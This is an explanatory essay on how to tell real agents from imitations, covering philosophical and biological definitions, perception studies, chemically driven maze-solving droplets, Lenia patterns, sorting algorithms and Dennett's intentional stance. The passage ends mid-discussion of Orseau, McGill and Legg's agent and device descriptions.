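# Recognising agency in matter and in algorithms: criteria for telling agents from imitations

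## What it means to tell an agent from an imitation

Agency is the capacity of a system to act for goals, which people have and rocks lack. Many other things, some alive and some not, behave as though they had it, and biologists, philosophers and engineers disagree about which of them really have it.

In the late 1950s the biologist David Rogers of Vanderbilt University filmed through a microscope as a neutrophil (a kind of white blood cell) crawled among red blood cells after a single bacterium. The bacterium zigzags, and the neutrophil turns after it and eventually engulfs it. The neutrophil is presumably following a chemical trail, but Ball (2023), who describes the film in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, thinks it nearly impossible to watch without seeing a predator and its prey. Another case is a thermostat set to 20 degrees. When the room cools below that temperature, a switch closes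 and the heating runs. When the room is warm again, the switch opens. If somebody leaves a window open, the heating runs for longer.

Both systems show goal-directedness: they reach or keep a certain state by varied routes and despite disturbance. Many people would still call the cell an agent and the thermostat an imitation, meaning a system that behaves like an agent but fails some further criterion. It is hard to say what that criterion is. Perhaps what counts is that the cell is alive, that it repairs itself, or that a long history of natural selection produced its chase. Perhaps it is only that somebody set the thermostat's target, whereas nobody set the cell's. These criteria classify other systems differently, so a thing can be an imitation by one and an agent by another. Even the cell is not a clear example of an agent, since it is part of a human body and its chase serves the body's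 defence.

### Some distinctions

Arguments about whether something is an agent often confuse what agency is, what would be evidence of it, and which things have it. A fever is evidence of an infection but is not the infection itself, and a doctor who confused the two would misjudge some patients. Similarly, two people may agree that an agent must have its own goals but disagree about whether watching a system could ever reveal them. *Generative models of living development* (2026), a paper on artificial life (the attempt to build systems with the properties of living things), accepts that a synthetic system might coordinate its own sensing and action, and even maintain itself. But it holds that behaviour alone cannot establish "genuine agency", which it says requires a first-person perspective. If agency instead means only the steady pursuit of a target, watching a system's behaviour for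 long enough would establish it.

People's idea of agency also depends on the example they start from. Philosophers have mostly started from deliberate human action, and Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that this makes it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler.

A system has as-if agency when it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, whether or not anything in the system corresponds to that description. Real agency requires that something does, though some philosophers doubt that there is anything further to find. The philosopher Samir Okasha insists on the distinction in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), an essay on agency in biology, and suspects that "agency" is often just a grand word for the ability to respond flexibly. In the same essay, the theoretical biologist James DiFrisco goes further, arguing that one cannot test whether organisms devise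 their own goals unless they can report on their mental states. The essay replies that a hare running from a fox is really trying to escape, and that it did not have that goal until the fox appeared. But a thermostat also turns the heating on only when the room gets cold, so a goal that arises on the spot may still be only as-if.

Exposing an imitation requires a necessary condition for agency, which every agent meets, and confirming an agent requires a sufficient one, which only agents meet. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) propose three conditions that they claim are each necessary and together sufficient. A system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be the active source of its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions by its own norms, which are standards by which what it does can succeed or fail. They argue that each condition is necessary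 using cases that lack just one. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is a distinct individual and the source of the movement, but does not regulate it by any norm. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's own norm (a survivable temperature) is met, but the mother is the active source of the warming. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues offer less support for sufficiency, saying that they find it very hard to conceive of a system that meets all three conditions and is not an agent.

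Conditions like these give a yes-or-no answer, but the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that agency is not a yes-or-no phenomenon, and several recent accounts treat it as a matter of degree. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) profile each system along seven dimensions: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A sponge larva that swims towards light and anchors on a reef ranks low on these dimensions, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room. Chai and Railton argue that both still differ fundamentally from a grain of sand tossed about by a current, even where their paths look alike. *Mind Everywhere* (2026) is also permissive, counting any system that can promote its goals as an agent, including a single cell or a social group. Treating agency as a matter of degree still leaves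 the problem of where it begins. Chai and Railton grant a minimal form of agency to motion-sensitive light switches, but remark that nobody credits them with much.

### The test cases

Nine cases recur in what follows, because each makes trouble for at least one criterion or gives it something to rule out.

- **Rock:** it lasts for ages without doing anything, and a criterion that lets it in has gone wrong.
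- **Flame:** its heat helps to keep up the supply of fuel and air on which it depends.
- **Hurricane:** it is organised, persistent and destructive, with no apparent goal.
- **Thermostat:** it holds a temperature that somebody else chose.
- **Gliding bird:** the wind does nearly all the work, and the bird makes small corrections.
- **Bacterium:** it swims towards food and away from poisons without a nervous system.
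- **Moving droplet:** a drop of oil can travel across a dish as if it were looking for something.
- **Chess program:** it finds ways to checkmate against all sorts of defences, and losing costs it nothing.
- **AI agent:** in the industry's sense, this is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans and takes actions over many steps.

### Sensing and acting, or acting on one's own behalf

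Computer science uses the word "agent" broadly. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook of artificial intelligence, in its chapter *Intelligent Agents*, applies it to anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, which may be motors, a screen or a network connection. An "agent function" describes the agent's behaviour completely by assigning an action to every possible sequence of inputs, f : P* → A, where P* is the set of input sequences and A the set of actions. The textbook's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. The definition sets no conditions on an agent's internal workings, so a long enough lookup table would qualify. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides based on the textbook, accordingly lists thermostats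 as agents alongside humans and robots.

Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent a tool for analysing systems and deny that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. They write that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 after receiving "2 + 2 =", but that doing so would hardly help anyone understand calculators. The industry's phrase "AI agent" descends from this usage, and applying it to a program does not by itself establish whether the program has agency.

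Biologists usually ask for more. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, who defines an agent as a system that "can act on its own behalf in an ...". The thermostat seems to fail this test, since the occupant chose the 20 degrees and is the one who gets cold when the heating breaks. Ball similarly argues that robots have only a "pseudo-agency" because a designer imposes the goal. Acting "on its own behalf" has to mean something like acting in a way that can go well or badly by a standard that belongs to the system. It cannot mean acting selfishly, or a nurse looking after a patient would not be an agent.

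How much agency requires is unsettled. Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium as an agent because its swimming helps keep it in existence. *Biological Agency* (2016) reserves the word for conscious organisms that strive to make their situation more to their liking, which excludes thermostats, computers and even mosquitoes. Asking who supplied the goals doesn't help much either. Chai and Railton observe that humans specify most of the end goals of present AI systems, but they see nothing in the general idea of agency that requires goals to come from outside. And if the bacterium's goals come from natural selection, as DiFrisco holds, the bacterium did not devise its own goals either.

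"Acting" needs as much care as "own behalf". An agent need not supply the energy for what it does. The wind carries a gliding bird, yet flying to a chosen spot looks like something the bird does. Barandiaran and colleagues also object to calling a system an agent because changes inside it regularly come before changes in its surroundings. They compare two people in the air below a cliff, one who dived and one who fell. Except for a split second at the edge, the physics is almost the same.

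Their own solution is to look at who alters the terms of the interaction. Write S for the state of the system, E for the state of its environment and Q for the conditions under which they affect each other. Each then changes in a way that depends on both:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

So far the relation is symmetrical. A third equation, Δp = H(S), makes it asymmetrical, but holds only for a limited time. It describes how the system's own state S changes p, some part of the conditions Q. A diver uses her muscles to leave the rock, and then gravity makes her fall. A bird tilts a wing and so changes how the wind acts on it. This condition alone does not exclude tremors, so the definition also requires norms.

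### Why human judgement is a poor detector

People cannot simply recognise an agent when they see one. The classic evidence comes from *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944). Heider and Simmel cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard, and made a frame-by-frame film, about two and a half minutes long, of the shapes moving around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. Thirty-four undergraduate women watched it twice and were asked only to write down what happened. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". All the others wrote about living beings, usually people and in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story.

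The experimenters told a second group of 36 viewers to treat the shapes as persons, so their answers cannot show that people do so unprompted, but they do show how much the viewers agreed. Thirty-five described the large triangle in words such as aggressive, mean or bullying, and half of the group saw two men fighting over a woman. A third group, of 44, saw the film backwards and answered questions that again presupposed persons. All but two described human actions, though their stories varied far more.

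Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of the movement led to which interpretation, not whether the viewers were right. This limits what the experiment can show about detecting agents, because a viewer can write that a triangle "chases" a disc without believing it. The experimenters used such words themselves because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. There was also real purpose behind the movements, since two people had arranged them. The experiment does show that the right pattern of motion is enough to make nearly everyone describe it in terms of goals. Later researchers have got similar effects with other shapes and plots, some in clips of 13 to 23 seconds, according to the review *When shapes are more than shapes* (2023). Chimpanzees may be less inclined to see agency in moving shapes, judging by the title of *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual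 animals, but not to self-propelled shapes* (2026).

People also fail to recognise agency where it exists. Ball recounts that Descartes attributed agency only to humans and regarded the behaviour of other animals as machine-like.

Conversational programs may be harder to judge than cardboard, and Macrine's *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) offers a hypothesis about why. The usual evolutionary explanation for seeing agents where there are none is that mistaking a rustle for a predator did our ancestors little harm, while the opposite mistake could kill them, so selection favoured minds that detect agents too readily. Macrine thinks this explains why people first respond to a chatbot as if somebody were there, but not why they continue after they learn and accept that nobody is. She suggests they continue because, until recently, fluent and responsive conversation came only from living bodies, which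 could starve or come to harm. Puppets and recorded voices were partial exceptions, since each had a living person behind it. On her account, people therefore perceive such conversation as a sign of a living agent, and learning about language models does not change that perception.

Macrine describes an experiment that could count against this hypothesis. Participants would use two interfaces to the same language model, one with text only and one with a synthetic voice and first-person phrasing. All of them would hear, and confirm, that both are language models with no inner life. During use, the experimenters would record how quickly people correct or excuse the system's errors, how much they disclose and how far they trust its advice. Afterwards, they would ask whether the system has a mind. Macrine's hypothesis predicts that stated beliefs should hardly differ between the interfaces, while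 behaviour should change with the voice. If behaviour followed stated belief, or did not differ between the interfaces, that would count against the hypothesis. The hypothesis would also need substantial revision if long use led people to attribute less agency to these systems while talking to them.

The existing evidence is suggestive. Macrine cites an experiment with 2,165 participants in which adding a voice raised both anthropomorphism scores and the perceived accuracy of the answers. Macrine also cites a review which found that people ascribe beliefs and goals to artificial systems even when they acknowledge that the systems have none. But such ascriptions could be as-if talk, as with the triangles, so the proposed test measures behaviour as well as words. The hypothesis covers only conversational programs; Macrine leaves out language models with persistent memory, tools or the added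 software that makes them AI agents.

Macrine's classification makes it harder to call the users' response a mistake. She puts chatbots on the same level of organisation as thermostats, below bacteria, because they do not maintain themselves, but she also lists them as capable of goal-directed problem-solving in her table of forms of agency. By that table, users are right to take a chatbot for a goal-directed problem-solver but wrong to take it for something that can die.

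Responsibility and moral status both depend on whether something is an agent or only imitates one. Nobody blames a hurricane, for example. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, links the question of whether individuals have causal powers of their own to self-determination, free will and responsibility. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* (2022) notes that philosophers also discuss agency together with moral status, which is whether a thing's interests count for their own sake. Something can have moral status without being responsible for anything, as a newborn baby does.

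## Droplets and small programs that behave like agents

Some oil droplets and short computer programs are among the most convincing imitations of agency. They are also simple enough that researchers can often explain their behaviour step by step, and far more completely than that of a living cell.

### How a droplet moves

A droplet has no motor and moves by surface tension, the pull that makes a liquid's surface behave like a stretched skin. Soap and other surfactants weaken this pull. Where the pull is uneven, liquid at the surface flows from the weaker side to the stronger. Physicists call this flow the Marangoni effect.

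A droplet can produce the unevenness itself. *Artificial life of an active droplets system* (Scandola, Holler and colleagues, 2025) describes oil droplets that float on water and release a surfactant. At first the surfactant spreads about equally in all directions. Then, probably by chance, a little more of it collects on one side, and the droplet drifts towards the cleaner water. The droplet releases surfactant as it moves, so the water behind it holds more than the water in front, and the drift continues. It stops when surfactant covers the whole surface evenly, although evaporation can delay this.

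*Self-propulsion of chemically-active droplets* (Michelin, 2022) describes droplets that slowly dissolve in a surrounding liquid as tiny clusters of surfactant molecules carry their oil away. The oil-filled clusters raise the surface tension nearby and push the droplet away from them, so it avoids its own trail. Fresh surfactant lowers the tension, and the resulting flow along the droplet's surface drives it towards places with more surfactant. Researchers use the word chemotaxis for movement along a chemical gradient in both droplets and bacteria.

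### Droplets that solve mazes

In 2010 Lagzi and colleagues used an acidity gradient to move a droplet through a maze. According to *Physical maze solvers. All twelve prototypes implement 1961 Lee algorithm* (2016), they filled a small silicone maze with a solution of potassium hydroxide, a strong alkali, and the gradient formed in about 40 seconds. They placed a one-microlitre droplet of oil mixed with a fatty acid at the start of the maze. The alkali strips more protons from the fatty acid on one side of the droplet than on the other, which makes the surface tension uneven. The droplet then moves along the steepest gradient, which lies along the shortest path to the exit. *The dry history of liquid computers* (2018) describes a similar experiment with a droplet of decanol (an alcohol) in a salt gradient.

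It is debatable how much of the solving the droplet does. Lee's algorithm finds routes in two steps. It first spreads a wave from the destination through every open corridor, marking each place with its distance, and then traces the marks back from the start. In the maze, the spreading chemical carries out the first step, and the droplet carries out only the second. Jin, Krüger and Maass (2016) showed in *Chemotaxis and auto-chemotaxis of self-propelling artificial droplet swimmers* that the droplets depend on the chemical to find the route. Their droplets kept to the best route when there was a surfactant gradient, since dead ends and detours led down it, but wandered through the whole maze when there was none.

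In *Automated decision-making by chemical echolocation in active droplets*, Mukhopadhyay, Niu and colleagues (2026) removed the signal from the maze's exit, and their droplets still got out. The maze had 17 junctions, and at each one a droplet could enter either a dead end or the path to the exit. The droplets were about 4 millimetres across and floated on acidic water. Each droplet released a polymer that lowers the water's surface tension, so the droplet moved away from places where the polymer collected.

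As a droplet approaches a junction, its polymer builds up in the dead-end arm but disperses in the open one, and the difference steers the droplet into the open arm. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this chemical echolocation, because the walls send back a signal that the droplet produced. They also observed liquid flowing back out of the dead end and pushing the droplet towards the open side.

In 60 runs, the droplets took the correct arm at the first attempt about 80% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. At that rate, a droplet still makes three or four wrong turns in 17 junctions. It usually comes back out of the dead end, so to an observer it appears to notice a mistake and correct it. The droplets took 321 seconds on average to get out. Droplets also carried a piece of cardboard and a foam ball to the exit.

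One equation of motion covers both this droplet and a droplet that seeks a source at the exit:

m dv/dt = −γv + β∇c + noise

Here m is the droplet's mass, v its velocity, γ the drag of the liquid, ∇c the gradient of the chemical's concentration c, and β a constant that gives the droplet's sensitivity to that gradient. Source-seeking droplets have a positive β and move towards the exit, which releases the chemical, while echolocating droplets have a negative β and move away from chemical they have released themselves. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues simulated both kinds a thousand times in the same maze. The echolocating droplets took 78 minutes on average to get out, although they were not responding to anything at the exit. The source-seeking droplets took longer, 191 minutes on average, because the signal from the exit was too faint to follow from far away.

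The ways echolocation fails also show that the exit itself plays no part in it. Echolocation leads the droplet to the exit only if the exit opens onto enough space for the polymer to disperse. If the experimenters had put the target at the end of a closed passage, the droplet would have tended to avoid it. The droplet must also respond before the echo is out of date, and much faster than random drift would carry it down the wrong arm. The response must be strong enough to keep the droplet from moving at random, but not so strong that it reacts to every small gradient. In channels wider than about 50 droplet diameters, no useful echo comes back.

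Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compare their droplets to cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, which solve mazes by breaking down an attractant around them and so creating a gradient. The droplets also steer by gradients they produce, though they have none of the cells' complex machinery for processing information.

### How far droplets have got

*Towards Animate Droplets* (Forth, Malinowski and Volpe, 2025) grades droplets on three properties. A droplet is active if it converts energy into work, such as movement. It is adaptive if it senses changes and switches between ways of behaving. It is autonomous if it processes several inputs and chooses among varied responses without outside control.

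Self-propelled droplets are clearly active. Some are also adaptive to a degree, such as clusters of droplets that chase single droplets because chemicals pass between them. Autonomy is the least developed of the three properties. Forth and colleagues allow that a droplet in a maze may have rudimentary autonomy, but add that one could easily say it simply follows a concentration gradient between walls. They find droplets with oscillating chemical reactions inside more promising. Theoretical work suggests that groups of these could solve logical problems, though nobody has yet built one. Forth and colleagues conclude that true autonomy in synthetic droplets is still some way off.

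Jeggle and Wittkowski (2025), in *Intelligent matter consisting of active particles*, rank matter by its components. Responsive matter can sense and act. Adaptive matter also has a network that passes information between its parts. Intelligent matter has memory as well and can learn from its environment. They know of no system of active particles that learns without external training, and they consider memory the hardest component to build. On this scale a maze-solving droplet is probably only responsive. Its chemical trail records where it has been, but the trail is in the water and fades.

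Both scales measure what a system can do but not whether it does anything on its own behalf, so even a fully autonomous droplet delivering a drug might be serving only its designer's goal.

### Fifty droplets from start to standstill

Groups of droplets can look even more lifelike than single ones. Scandola and colleagues put 25 red and 25 blue droplets in a dish less than 9 centimetres wide and filmed them for several hours. The droplets differed only in their dye, which affects surface tension. A neural network located each droplet in every frame, and other software joined the positions into tracks and smoothed out errors.

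One of their measurements, polarisation, shows how far the droplets move in the same direction. For N droplets with velocities v₁ to v_N it is the length of the average direction,

Φ = |(1/N) Σ vₖ/|vₖ||

averaged over ten-minute periods. It equals 1 when all the droplets move the same way and about 1/√N when their directions are unrelated, which is 0.2 for 25 droplets. A second measurement shows how closely the neighbours of each droplet form a regular hexagon, with 1 for a perfect one.

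The researchers divide the experiment into five stages. In the first, the droplets move without order, the red ones faster than the blue, and later form temporary groups. In the second, the blue droplets gather into a cluster. Their polarisation rises from 0.2 to about 0.5 and their hexagonal order to about 0.6, so the cluster seems to be a flock starting to travel together. But by the third stage the blue droplets have nearly stopped propelling themselves, and the cluster moves because red droplets keep bumping into it from different sides. In the fourth, the red droplets lose propulsion too, and the cluster slows. In the fifth, which the researchers call "death", the blue droplets lie almost still in a near-crystal with a ring of red ones around it. Three separate runs followed much the same sequence.

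The polarisation of the blue droplets begins and ends at 0.2. At the beginning it is 0.2 because the droplets are moving fast in unrelated directions. At the end they hardly move, and the value comes mostly from small errors in locating them.

The droplets stop because the surfactant gradually saturates the water and the air in the closed dish, which removes the gradients that drove them. They do nothing to prevent this, which counts against them on any view that requires agents to maintain themselves. Scandola and colleagues add that the exact chemistry is not yet fully understood.

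### Patterns that survive collisions

A program can imitate an organism's body as well as its movements. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each holding a number, which all change by the same rule according to the numbers nearby. In the best-known example, the Game of Life, each cell is either on or off, and some small patterns travel across the grid. Lenia is a continuous version in which each cell holds a value between 0 and 1. At every step, the program updates the value a of each cell as follows:

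new a = clip(a + Σ wₖGₖ(Kₖ * A))

Here A is the whole grid, and Kₖ * A is a weighted sum of the values around the cell. The growth function Gₖ turns this sum into an increase or a decrease, wₖ is the weight of that rule, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula has no term for a body, a sensor or a direction of travel.

Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, looked for versions of Lenia in which a pattern forms, moves and survives collisions. They used ten rules with 132 adjustable parameters, and added obstacles in which the pattern's matter rapidly disappears. A pattern can respond to an obstacle only after the obstacle damages it, which Hamon and colleagues compare to touch.

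Moving patterns are rare and usually fragile, so they automated the search:

1. The program tries 40 random settings of the rules and the starting pattern, and records where the matter ends up.
2. It picks a target position, usually a little farther away than any reached so far, and takes the stored settings that came closest.
3. It adjusts these settings, sometimes after random changes, to make the final state more like a disc at the target position.
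4. It tests the new settings with 20 random arrangements of obstacles, stores the result and picks another target.

Steps 2 to 4 run 120 times. The targets gradually move into the half of the grid that contains obstacles, where only a pattern that recovers from collisions can reach them.

Ten searches produced 1,600 settings, of which 486 gave stable moving patterns. Of these, 261 survived at least 95% of the basic obstacle tests, and Hamon and colleagues call them sensorimotor agents. A random search of 117,000 settings, using the same amount of computation, found only 30 stable moving patterns, 20 of which were robust.

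They then ran the ten best patterns through 45 tests under conditions that the search had not included. The patterns nearly always survived grids with up to 48 obstacles. They also withstood cells that updated at random times, altered starting states and considerable changes of scale. Fast-moving obstacles and heavy noise often destroyed them.

To see how the pattern avoids obstacles, the researchers erased part of it with no obstacle nearby. It grew back and changed direction. The turn is part of how the pattern recovers its shape, so it has no separate procedure for avoiding obstacles.

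The positions that guided the search appear only in the program that adjusted the settings. The finished pattern has no access to them, so it would carry on as before if someone moved the target. But in a further experiment, Hamon and colleagues added a disc that attracts the pattern, and steered the pattern by moving the disc. They left the pattern's own rules unchanged and searched for a suitable rule for how the disc affects nearby cells. When they removed the disc, the pattern went back to its usual behaviour. A change in its surroundings can therefore make a pattern start to follow a moving target, much as a nail follows a magnet.

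Hamon and colleagues claim only a primitive form of agency for their patterns. They acknowledge that the tests are specific to their system and suggest that future versions could make patterns need food or energy to survive.

### Do sorting programs delay gratification?

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, make a bolder claim about sorting algorithms, which are even simpler. These are short procedures for putting numbers in order, and computer science students learn them early. Bubble sort, for example, goes through a list repeatedly and swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order.

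Zhang and colleagues changed standard sorting algorithms in two ways. First, each number follows the sorting rule separately. In their version of bubble sort, every number compares itself with its neighbours and swaps places with one if the two are in the wrong order. In insertion sort, a number moves left step by step into an already sorted part, and in selection sort, each number has a target place in the list and moves there if it can. Second, they made some of the numbers "frozen", or broken. These never start a swap, and in some experiments the other numbers cannot move them either.

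Their model was the developing body, where tissues can reach the right arrangement from an abnormal start. Tadpoles with scrambled faces, for instance, still grow into frogs with largely normal faces. The self-acting versions coped with damage better than the conventional ones. When one number was broken but others could still move it, the self-acting bubble sort put everything in order in every run. With three such numbers, it left 2.64 errors on average. This is goal-directedness in the modest sense of reaching a state despite disturbance.

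Zhang and colleagues go further, reporting that all their algorithms show delayed gratification, which they define as temporarily moving away from a goal in order to gain more later. The claim draws on William James, who in 1890 contrasted Romeo with a magnet. Two magnets separated by a piece of wood will never go around it to meet, because they would first have to move apart, whereas Romeo will find a way around a wall to reach Juliet.

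They measured progress by "sortedness", the percentage of numbers that are larger than the number to their left (the first number counts automatically). Whenever sortedness fell and then rose again, they calculated

D = (rise − fall) / fall

so D is positive whenever the recovery is larger than the loss. The trouble is that sortedness can fall when nothing has gone wrong. Take the list 2, 4, 1, 3 with no broken numbers. Only 4 and 1 are neighbours in the wrong order, so bubble sort has to swap them first.

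| List | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 0 |

Sortedness falls by 25 points and then rises by 50, which gives D = 1, but the program had no other move to make, so it did not put off any gain. It also did not move away from its goal by the more natural measure in the last column, which counts all pairs in the wrong order, not just neighbours. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order always removes exactly one such pair. Bubble sort and this form of insertion sort make no other kind of swap, so the count never rises, even when some numbers are broken.

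Any successful sort should also produce positive values of D. If sortedness dips but ends at 100%, the rises after the first dip must total at least as much as the falls.

Zhang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They point out that a random walker also sometimes moves away from its goal, so real delayed gratification should increase when there are obstacles to get around. The average D for bubble sort rose from 0.24 with no broken numbers to 0.37 with three, and for insertion sort it rose from 1.10 to 1.19. So about two thirds of the bubble-sort score, and more than nine tenths of the insertion-sort score, was present without any obstacles. Selection sort had the highest scores but showed no clear trend.

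The increase is consistent, but it does not show that the programs take detours because of the obstacles. Broken numbers delay some swaps and so change the order of the others, which alone could change how sortedness rises and falls. A marble rolling down a board also zigzags more when the board has more pins, though it does not plan its route. For the term "delayed gratification" to fit, a program would have to pass up an available improvement because an obstacle made a longer route better. Bubble sort and insertion sort do not do this, so for them the term describes the measure more than the behaviour.

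Zhang and colleagues think the result is more remarkable because nothing in the programs checks whether a move has helped. They describe the rules as "purely open-loop with no feedback". That seems slightly too strong, since each number is compared with others before it moves, though nothing keeps track of the list as a whole. The lack of a check on whether moves help also weakens the comparison with the developing body, whose cells correct their errors by feedback, according to the same paper.

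The study also found, surprisingly, that numbers following the same algorithm tend to cluster. When the researchers mixed bubble-sort and selection-sort numbers at random, the chance that a neighbour was of the same type rose from 50% to a peak of 72%, then fell back to 50% as the list became sorted. In a control where the two types followed identical rules, the peak was 65%. The numbers have no means of detecting each other's type, although Zhang and colleagues write that the numbers act as if they had an affinity for each other. The likely explanation, which the researchers also suggest, is that selection sort needs fewer swaps, so its numbers arrive earlier and end up together for a while.

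vladiim, a pseudonymous forum poster, objects in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?* that once each number acts for itself, researchers are no longer studying the original algorithm. This is a fair point about the clustering, which could not occur in the conventional versions. It does not affect the claim about delayed gratification, because the conventional versions also scored above zero on that.

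### What tests of behaviour can and cannot show

One can test whether a system that reaches its apparent goal is pursuing that goal by moving the target, blocking the route or damaging the system. Each test rules out some imitations. A clockwork toy that happens to roll to the exit of a maze will roll to the same place after someone moves the exit. A magnet blocked by a piece of wood does not reach its target, and a thermostat with a cut wire stays broken.

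Moving the target also distinguishes the two kinds of maze-solving droplet. If an experimenter moved the chemical source into a dead end, a source-seeking droplet should follow it there once the new gradient had formed, while an echolocating droplet should still head for the open exit. The test therefore shows what a system's behaviour depends on, but not that the system has a goal. A nail would pass it with a magnet as the target, and the Lenia pattern passed it with the disc as the target.

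Blocking the route can mislead in a different way. If someone closed a corridor in Lagzi and colleagues' maze, the chemical would spread by another route, and the steepest gradient would then lie along the new shortest path. The droplet would follow that path. An observer might conclude that the droplet had planned a new route, though it would be responding to the gradient around it as before.

Lenia patterns grow back after damage, and the sorting programs get most of the numbers in order even when some are broken. But a dented raindrop also becomes round again, because surface tension pulls it into shape. A system can recover by actively repairing itself or simply by settling into its most stable state, and the two may look the same from outside.

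For any finite set of tests, some fixed response could happen to produce the right behaviour in all of them. More tests help, since the fixed response has to become more elaborate to pass them all. At some point it may be simpler to predict the system by assuming that it has a goal, and some philosophers think that this is all there is to having one. Zhang and colleagues take a similar view. They define a system as having a goal if it can, at least to some extent, still reach a particular state despite various obstacles, so passing the tests is enough. They also argue that underestimating agency has harmful consequences, including missed opportunities in medicine and serious ethical mistakes.

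Anyone who wants more than this has to look beyond behaviour. The explanation of how the droplets work made them seem like imitations, and further observation of their paths would not have had the same effect. But having a physical explanation cannot disqualify them. Zhang and colleagues point out that the behaviour of living things must also be consistent with the physics of their smallest parts, and a bacterium's chemotaxis is chemistry too. So someone who thinks that a *Dictyostelium* cell is an agent and a droplet is not must name a difference other than their success in mazes.

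## Agency as the description that predicts best

The difference between a droplet and a fox may lie in how we can best predict what each will do. Anyone who knows where the surfactant is can predict the droplet from surface tension alone. Nobody can predict the fox from its chemistry, and it is far easier to predict it from what it wants and where it thinks the hare is. On one influential view, being an agent is nothing more than being best predicted from wants and beliefs.

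### The intentional stance

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. The first is the physical stance, in which we predict a system's behaviour from its material and the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. The second is the design stance, in which we assume that the system will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction may fail if someone fills the clock with liquid helium.

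The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs it ought to have in its situation and which desires it ought to have, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. In chess this rarely picks out a single move, but it can reduce many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen sensible ones. The stance works on people nearly all the time, on most other mammals, and on chess programs. It even works a little on lightning. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground, and that you can protect a water pump by giving the lightning a more obvious path.

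Dennett holds that a true believer is any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance. He therefore does not divide these cases into systems that really have beliefs and systems that are merely useful to treat as if they did. If the same is true of agency, a system that we treat as if it were an agent really is one, provided that this description predicts its behaviour well enough.

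Any object can be described as having beliefs and desires, but Dennett rules out objects such as lecterns and rocks because the description adds no predictive power. One could say that the lectern in a lecture room believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will not move. But we already knew that it would stay put, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

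A harder problem is that some observers need the intentional stance more than others. An engineer can understand a thermostat without it. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who can predict human beings particle by particle, and asked whether people would then be believers only from a human point of view. Dennett replies that the Martians would still be missing something. Suppose a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords, but countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, and only the intentional stance shows what all these movements have in common. How well the stance works is an objective fact, even though anyone is free not to adopt it.

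The thermostat is also a borderline case because its control mechanism isn't specific to temperature. Connected to a water tank or a train, it would regulate the water level or the speed, so there is little reason to say that it has beliefs about temperature in particular. Dennett imagines adding an eye that recognises shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device becomes harder to use for anything other than heating a room, and its "beliefs" become more definite. So although Dennett states his criterion only in terms of prediction, a system that meets it in full must also be complicated inside.

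### When a pattern is real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains what makes a pattern objective using a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Transmitting the picture dot by dot always takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few errors, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett defines a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anybody has thought of that description. As the errors increase, the list of exceptions grows until describing the bars is no longer more efficient, and the pattern is gone.

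He applies this to the Game of Life, in which somebody could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of some ten trillion cells. The rule of the game predicts every cell without error, but using it to predict a single chess move would mean following trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who realises that the pattern plays chess can instead look for White's best move. This prediction is riskier, since the program may play badly or stray debris may break it, but it takes far less work. By this standard, a chess program is a real player, even if it has nothing to lose.

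The definition allows more than one real pattern in the same data. Two people might interpret a friend's beliefs and desires somewhat differently, yet both predict her behaviour well over the years. Their predictions would sometimes disagree, and each would dismiss different failures as noise. Dennett holds that there may then be no deeper fact about which interpretation captures her real beliefs.

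### Agents against devices

Dennett gives no procedure for deciding which stance predicts better, but *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) does. It calls a description of a system a device if it assigns outputs to inputs directly, and an agent if it specifies a goal and derives the outputs from that. Every system has descriptions of both kinds. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor description of a thrown stone because it does not explain why the path is a parabola. For a thermostat, the device description "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as the agent description "keep the temperature close to the setting". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can choose good moves without looking ahead. A device description of this network would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, while the agent description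 "it wants to win" takes one line.

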